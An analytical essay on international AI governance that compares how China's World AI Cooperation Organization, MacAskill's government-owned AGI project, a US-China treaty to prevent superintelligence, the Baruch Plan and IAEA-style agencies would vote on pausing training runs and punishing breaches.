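Many governments have had little part in AI governance so far. According to Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI found that 118 of the 193 member states, most of them developing countries, took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. All seven were outside the UN, and they included those of the G7 and G20, which most countries cannot join. The figure therefore measures exclusion from such groups and doesn't cover forums that are open to all states. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global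 Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important initiatives.

China has built an organization for those states. Its premier proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (China Daily, *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Twelve founders were Asian, ten were African, and the rest included Russia, Brazil and Serbia (TNW, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Tanzania and Iran (CCTV News, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson (quoted in 曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*,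 2026).

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared China's proposal with 14 other AI agreements and institutions. The Western-led ones tend to admit states that share certain values and to concentrate on rights and safety. UN bodies are open to all but start from human rights. Only China's proposal would create a standing organization that admits any sovereign state, regardless of its values, and puts development first. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but the team gave the organization one point out of five for its formal machinery, because in June it had no voting rules, budget or secretariat.

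Their comparison also shows that the existing clubs are unsuited to restraining frontier AI. A club that admits only like-minded democracies excludes China, and a club of frontier developers would be pointless without China.

The organization's voting rules remain unclear even as governments ratify the agreement. 孙 and 周 (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, report that the agreement covers the organization's structure and decision procedures, but do not describe them. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Russia's government accepted it later that month, according to Казаков's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Neither announcement covers who votes or how. The members' stated commitment to sovereign equality and consultation suggests equal votes or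 consensus, but the AIIB shows that China also accepts weighted votes. The UN Charter requires members to register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them, so the rules should eventually become public.

The organization's appeal does not depend on its voting rules. Caixin Global (2026) reports that China promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 nations. The organization's main functions are harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). None of these functions would stop a training run. 孙 and 周 write that membership will not place "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others.

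A state could therefore belong to both the Shanghai organization and an AI body with inspectors, but it might see no reason to join the second. The Shanghai organization offers training and shared software and asks for very little, while the AI body would bring inspections and possible penalties. A government without frontier developers might see no benefit in joining it. The two organizations could also set different safety standards, and a developer that failed one test could point to its pass on the other. The founders of an AI body could reduce both risks by offering practical help of their own and by agreeing on common tests with the Shanghai organization early, before each has its own standards to defend.

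### The UN vote of November 2026

In late November a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft confirms that the UN should convene governments to discuss how civilian AI can help development, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States objected that it favored particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that it tried to influence another UN process before the real discussions had taken place. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure. A Russian diplomat told RIA Novosti that supporters wanted a digital future in which a few states and corporations did not dictate to them (Алешин, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, 2026).

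America's allies in Europe and Asia evidently accept some UN role in AI, so the November vote was not a split between poor and rich countries over whether the UN should govern it. In February, the General Assembly had approved the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, as Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and those allies voted in favor. Their objection in November was to a particular text and how it came about. Zambia, which had promoted AI training for poorer countries at the UN alongside China, abstained because developing countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Global Dialogue, and a right to attend is of limited use to governments that can't afford the travel.

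The result also depended on the voting rule. The draft won 58 percent of the yes and no votes, enough for a simple majority but not a two-thirds majority. Its 79 supporters were 41 percent of all UN members, so it would have failed if abstentions had counted against it, as they do for the IMF's special majorities. Under the illustrative formula that gives computing power a weight of 20 percent, the United States and the EU would together have 38.4 percent of the votes and could block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority.

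The General Assembly can safely pass a resolution over the objections of the states with most of the computing power, because its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. In an AI body with equal votes, the same majority could order a pause that those states would have to carry out. If votes were weighted, those states could block a measure that most of the world's governments wanted, and these governments could turn to other organizations that already exist.

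## Published designs for an AI body and how their rules would work

Researchers have published many plans for governing AI internationally, but few include a voting rule precise enough to test. Two that do are a plan for an AI developer owned by several governments and a draft treaty to stop superintelligence development. In 1946 the United States proposed a body to control atomic energy, with a much bolder rule on vetoes than either of these.

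Two cases show the weak points of each design. In the first, inspectors report that a training run in the United States or China is dangerous, but the country where it is taking place opposes a pause that the other members want. In the second, a founding member has secretly trained a model that the rules forbid.

### A developer owned by governments

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, modeled his plan on Intelsat, the satellite organization. The organization he proposes would build advanced AI as well as oversee it. Its goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Members would own shares in the project and agree not to let anyone use more than 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train a model without the project's approval.

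MacAskill proposes nine founding countries for the project. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence with each other. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of chips. He leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later. He does not propose China as a founder because he presumes that the United States would refuse.

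Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that respect the training limit and do not attack members, with half split equally and half in proportion to population. Other countries and large companies could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but companies would get no votes.

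A country needs more than 1 percent of the investment to get a seat on the Board. India, with about 18 percent of the world's people, would receive roughly 0.9 percent from the reserve. Even if that counted as investment, India would have to buy more shares to get a seat.

Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States would make them alone. By the Banzhaf index, it would have all the power and every other member would have none, as Luxembourg once did. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. In the plan's draft treaty, these include choosing the company that builds the AI, limiting the values the AI may be trained to follow, releasing a model, enforcing the rules and amending the treaty.

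In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions also require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The draft treaty omits this requirement. That may be an oversight in what he describes as work in progress, but the other founders' influence depends almost entirely on the requirement.

### How the United States could reach two-thirds alone

If countries held all the equity, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach the two-thirds required for a major decision. The other eight founders have 15 points, so the nine together would pass that threshold by a third of a point.

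However, shares that companies own carry no votes, and presumably neither do shares that nobody has bought yet. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, only 77 percent of the equity would carry votes. The US would hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 percent, which is enough for it to meet the two-thirds test alone.

The result also depends on whether the reserved 10 percent carries voting rights, and the plan doesn't make this clear. It lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and offers a share of the profits to countries that are only in good standing.

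| Who holds the 23% | Does the reserved 10% vote? | US share of votes | Equity the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| Countries | No | 57.8% | 8 points |
| Companies, or nobody yet | Yes | 67.5% | None |
| Companies, or nobody yet | No | 77.6% | None |

If the reserve votes, companies have to buy at least 22 of the 23 points before the United States can meet the two-thirds test alone. If the reserve does not vote, 12 points are enough. The timing of share sales is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could probably control when shares are sold, and it would have a reason to prefer corporate buyers.

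The problem is worst before the first sale. The United States would already have at least 67.5 percent of the votes when the project chose its contractor and set the first limits on the AI's values.

Under the founders' test, the United States would still need the support of five of the other eight founders, no matter how many shares companies bought, so any four of the eight could block the United States. Another fix would be to require two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares. The United States would then always need 14.7 percentage points from other countries.

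### The two cases under MacAskill's plan

Pausing a training run is not on either list of major decisions. If inspectors wanted to pause a run in the project's American data centers and the United States objected, its 52 percent of the votes would be enough to keep the run going. The draft treaty does require the project to follow a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. If that policy required an automatic pause after a certain test result, the United States would have to break or change the policy to continue the run. But the policy could not pass without American votes, so the United States could block such a clause.

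Approving large training runs outside the project is not a major decision either. The United States could therefore license its own companies to train above the limit and refuse everyone else. If China joined and opposed a pause on one of its own runs, it would lose the vote. If it stayed out, the members could declare it no longer in good standing and cut it off from trade in AI, but they could not order it to stop the run.

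Votes on breaches work much the same way. The draft treaty treats enforcement as a major decision and does not require an accused member to abstain. If the United States broke the rules and every other country voted to enforce them, those countries would have at most 48 percent of the vote. If the Netherlands broke the rules, the United States could lead a successful vote for enforcement or protect the Netherlands by voting no.

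A body that builds AI also has a conflict of interest that an inspectorate does not. Every voting member would own a share of the profits, so each would lose money from a pause. The United States would lose the most and also have the most votes.

### Is it feasible?

Forethought argues that an international project is feasible because both the United States and other governments would be better off with one than without. If the United States is likely to dominate AGI anyway, it will join only if it keeps most of the control. In return for giving up a little, it would get other countries' money and researchers and a secure supply of chips. Other governments would get some influence over a technology they might otherwise have no say in.

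These governments could also make threats. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, and a group of countries could start a rival developer, as European countries did when they founded Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill suggests that they form a coalition to strengthen their position before they approach Washington. He concedes that many of the threats look unlikely today but expects governments to behave very differently if they believe AGI is close. He calls his support for the plan tentative and has grown more hesitant since he first wrote it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

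The nine founders would together have 67 percent of the votes. One reader objected that the plan amounts to a "permanent world dictatorship by Five Eyes", mistakenly attributing all 67 percent to the five English-speaking founders, who make up that intelligence alliance. The mistake does little to weaken the objection, since all nine founders together have only about 9 percent of the world's people. MacAskill accepts that the arrangement is unjust to most of humanity but defends it as possibly the only way to get meaningful international control.

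That defense is reasonable if the other founders can restrain the United States. The founders' test gives them a collective veto over the decisions that matter most. Without it, they would pay for 15 percent of the project and restrict their own developers in exchange for votes that might never change a result. The Netherlands and Japan would seem to have little reason to give up their bargaining power over chips on those terms.

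### A Board of two

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have the opposite aim in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like today's methods. Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and would stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades.

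The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the level at which MacAskill's members would need permission. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in 2025, used about three times the treaty's limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either can refuse. Smaller runs need no permission.

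The Board, called the Executive Council, would at first have two members, the United States and China. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto any decision of the Secretariat. The Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, would serve a four-year term, renewable once. Scher and colleagues chose this structure because no agreement would work without both countries, and because a small Board can change the rules quickly.

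Other countries could join the Board, but each would bring another veto. With two members, one of the four possible combinations of votes passes a proposal, compared with one of 32 with five members.

### Following one change through the rules

Two members who distrust each other may take months to agree, so the Director-General can act alone when waiting would be a security risk. The Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the number of chips anyone may keep outside monitored sites, and the definition of forbidden research. Such a change expires after 30 days unless the Board approves it.

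Suppose the Secretariat tests a newly trained model and finds that better methods have made training ten times as efficient. A run of 10^23 FLOP can now produce what used to take 10^24.

| Day | What happens | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Director-General lowers the ban from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP | Possibly the United States or China |
| 0 to 30 | Members halt runs above the new limit and report them | The Secretariat can let a run resume |
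| By 30 | The Board decides whether to keep the new limit | The United States or China |
| 31 | Without approval, the ban returns to 10^24 FLOP | Nobody |

The "possibly" in the first row reflects a serious gap in the treaty. One clause lets the change stay in force for 30 days, while another lets each Board member veto the Secretariat's decisions without limiting when. If members can veto the change from the first day, the emergency power lasts only until one of the two governments objects. The treaty also does not specify whether the Director-General may issue the same change again on day 31. If reissuing is allowed and members must wait 30 days to veto, the Director-General could keep a new limit in force indefinitely. Removing the Director-General would require both Board members, so either one could prevent it.

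A fixed limit also weakens as the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for two years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had once needed 9 × 10^24. The ban on research is meant to slow this down, but if some research continues despite the ban, a Board that cannot agree to lower the limit will in effect loosen it. If the limit instead fell automatically each year unless both members voted to stop the reduction, neither member could gain a looser limit by delaying.

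Appointments are another weak point. Only the Director-General can make emergency changes, and the two members must agree on who holds the post. Either could leave it empty when a term ended, as the United States did with judges' seats at the World Trade Organization. The budget also needs consensus, and the treaty has no provision for continuing the old one.

### The two cases under a Board of two

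Suppose an American company is halfway through a permitted training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP when monitoring reveals that the model has worrying abilities. The Secretariat can order a pause, but the United States can veto the order.

The damage would be smaller than under MacAskill's plan, because the run could not legally grow past 10^24 FLOP and a Chinese inspector would have had to approve it before it began. Stopping a bigger run would require no new decision, since the treaty already forbids it. The consensus requirement mostly protects the ban, because neither member can raise the limit over the other's objection, and it protects developers only when their runs are within the permitted range.

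A secret run above the limit is much harder to deal with. If China accused the United States, the United States would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. China could then ask the Board for a surprise inspection of the suspected site. If the Board agreed, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Board orders such inspections by consensus, and the treaty makes no exception for an accused member, so the United States could block the inspection and then block a finding that it had broken the rules.

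The treaty relies on force where the vote fails. Any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which range from sabotaging computers to military strikes on data centers. Except in an emergency, these are a last resort after measures such as sanctions. The other members promise not to retaliate. The Board reviews each action afterward, again by consensus, so a Board member that acted on false evidence could block a finding against itself.

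Scher and colleagues defend this as honest. They argue that states will act against a threat to their survival regardless of any treaty, and that clear conditions make misuse less likely. That may be true of a strike on a small country, but both founders have nuclear weapons. Either would find it very hard to keep a promise not to retaliate for an attack on its own territory, and the other would have to plan on retaliation.

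The provisions for detecting cheating are better. The Secretariat must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both governments, which may check it with their own satellites and other intelligence. Members must also offer asylum to people who expose violations.

The rule on inspections would be easy to improve by letting an inspection go ahead unless both Board members rejected it, so that an accuser could always get an inspection. The treaty already limits surprise inspections to 20 a year in each country, which would keep a rival from using them as harassment.

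### Everyone else

Most countries would have no vote under this treaty. The Board may invite some of them to its discussions, and all can attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments. But an amendment takes effect for every member as soon as the United States and China agree on it, so India could be bound by a rule it opposed.

To leave, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or destroy its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still face military action afterward if it tried to build superintelligence. The only term that clearly favors smaller members is that the Board's members pay the whole budget.

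Scher and colleagues expect other countries to join because of American and Chinese influence, and because members could keep buying and using monitored chips while outsiders could not. This would probably bring in many governments, but consent given to avoid losing access to chips is a weak basis for legitimacy. The two founders would give up little by letting the other members reject an amendment by a two-thirds vote, and the arrangement would be easier to defend.

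Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this treaty. They suggest starting with joint declarations, secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, none of which needs a voting rule.

### The plan that abolished the veto

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for atomic energy to a new UN commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

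Baruch insisted that violators be punished and that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The Security Council then had 11 members, and a decision needed seven votes. Under his plan, any seven members could punish a country, including a permanent member, for an atomic violation. The veto would remain on all other subjects.

In theory, this handles both cases better than the modern designs do. An authority that ran the dangerous plants itself could stop work in them without asking the host government to carry out an order, and an accused great power could not block its own punishment.

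The Soviet Union could expect to be outvoted on a Council where most members were friendly to the United States, so a rule that looked neutral would have exposed Moscow to punishment much more than Washington. The plan would also have left American bombs in place during the transition while putting Soviet mines and laboratories under foreign control. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning and destroying the weapons first and refused to give up the veto.

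In December 1946 the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where permanent members could still veto it, and the Soviet Union did so in 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

Dean Acheson, the American official who had overseen an earlier version of the plan, thought the punishment clause was a mistake because punishing a great power would have meant war under any voting rule, and Moscow could only see the clause as a threat. The same objection applies to an AI body that outvotes the United States or China.

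A reader of Forethought's plan suggested instead that Baruch failed because the race he wanted to prevent had already begun. The Soviet Union had its own bomb program by then and did not want to stop while it was behind. China could reason the same way about an American-led AI project, whatever share of the votes it was offered. But China is much closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in atomic weapons in 1946, so a freeze would leave it less far behind.

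### Agencies and forums

Other proposals concentrate on what an institution would do. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, or an adapted existing body, where governments, companies and academics would discuss policy and set standards.

They distinguish hard from soft international law by how precise a rule is, how binding it is, and whether a third party has the authority to interpret and apply it. This distinction explains why voting causes less trouble in a forum for standards, where a government that loses a vote on a recommendation can ignore it. In the first test case, the organization could recommend that developers pause, but the host government would decide whether they did. In the second, it could publish a standard that the founder had failed to meet. If members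 later made the standards binding, the companies' role would become much more contentious.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium in 2023. Scher and colleagues place it among plans for a joint global project to avoid a race. Like MacAskill's project, it would be the only place in the world where anyone could build the most advanced AI. Because of this monopoly, a vote to pause the project would also pause this work worldwide, and no rival developer could overtake it during the pause. But whoever controlled the Board would control the technology for everyone, so the founders would need to be even more careful about letting one member hold a majority.

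*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several later ideas, including Belfield's proposal for an International AI Agency modeled on the IAEA, alongside an agreement on chips and a US-led partnership to develop frontier AI. If the agency also copied the IAEA's voting rules, the United States could lose a vote on a pause or a breach by 18 to 17 but still veto enforcement at the Security Council. The agency and the partnership would need separate leaders and staff, because the agency would inspect the models that the US-led partnership developed.

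China's World AI Cooperation Organization is the closest to a functioning institution among the designs that governments have signed. Under its founding agreement, a Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The United States has not joined, so the Council could not bind it to pause a training run, whatever the Council's voting rule turns out to be.

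### Switches, keys and licenses

Some designs would back up votes with technology. In Forethought's plan, the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches for the project's data centers. If any of them could use a switch alone, New Zealand could stop a run even if the United States used its 52 percent of the votes to continue it. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this. In a milder version he mentions, each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the other eight founders owned half the chips, they could slow the project but not stop it.

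He would also encrypt the finished model and divide the key among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock it. Shamir's Secret Sharing can do this by hiding the key in a curve that any six points determine and giving each founder one point. Five founders together would learn nothing about the key. Splitting the key would give the founders' test some force even if the treaty left it out. It would protect the model less once the model is running, because the host of a data center might be able to copy the unlocked version.

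Scher and colleagues describe a system of licenses in which chips stop working unless several governments keep renewing their permission. If too few governments renew, training stops, whereas it would continue after a failed vote to pause it. If all the governments must renew, any one of them can stop every chip, including those that run hospital software. Requiring fewer renewals would be safer. If three of five governments had to renew, stopping the chips would take three refusals, so neither the United States nor China could do it alone.

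*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the international proposals it covers all depend on technical mechanisms that nobody has yet built to the standard a treaty would need. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop secure controls inside chips, and installing them would take longer.

### The designs side by side

The last column assumes that Belfield's agency would copy the IAEA's voting rules and could also order a pause. The results are based only on the formal rules and leave out kill switches and military force.

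| | MacAskill's project | US-China treaty | Baruch Plan | Agency with the IAEA's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine founders; others may buy in | Open to all states | UN members | Open to all states |
| Vote weights | By equity; US 52% | Equal on the Board; no votes for others | One vote each | One vote each |
| Threshold | Majority; two-thirds for major decisions, plus six of nine founders in the summary | Consensus of the Board | Seven of 11 to punish | Majority for most decisions |
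| Vetoes | US on everything | Each Board member | None on punishment | None on the Board; five at the Security Council |
| Seats | States with over 1% of investment | US and China at first | Security Council, 11 seats | 35 |
| Pause opposed by the US or China | US wins; China loses if it is a member | Either can block it, but larger runs are already illegal | The authority can stop its own plants | Can pass, but a veto can prevent enforcement |
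| Breach by a founder | No action against the US; others can be punished if the US agrees | The US or China can block inspection and a finding | Seven votes can punish anyone | Majority can find a breach; a veto can prevent sanctions |
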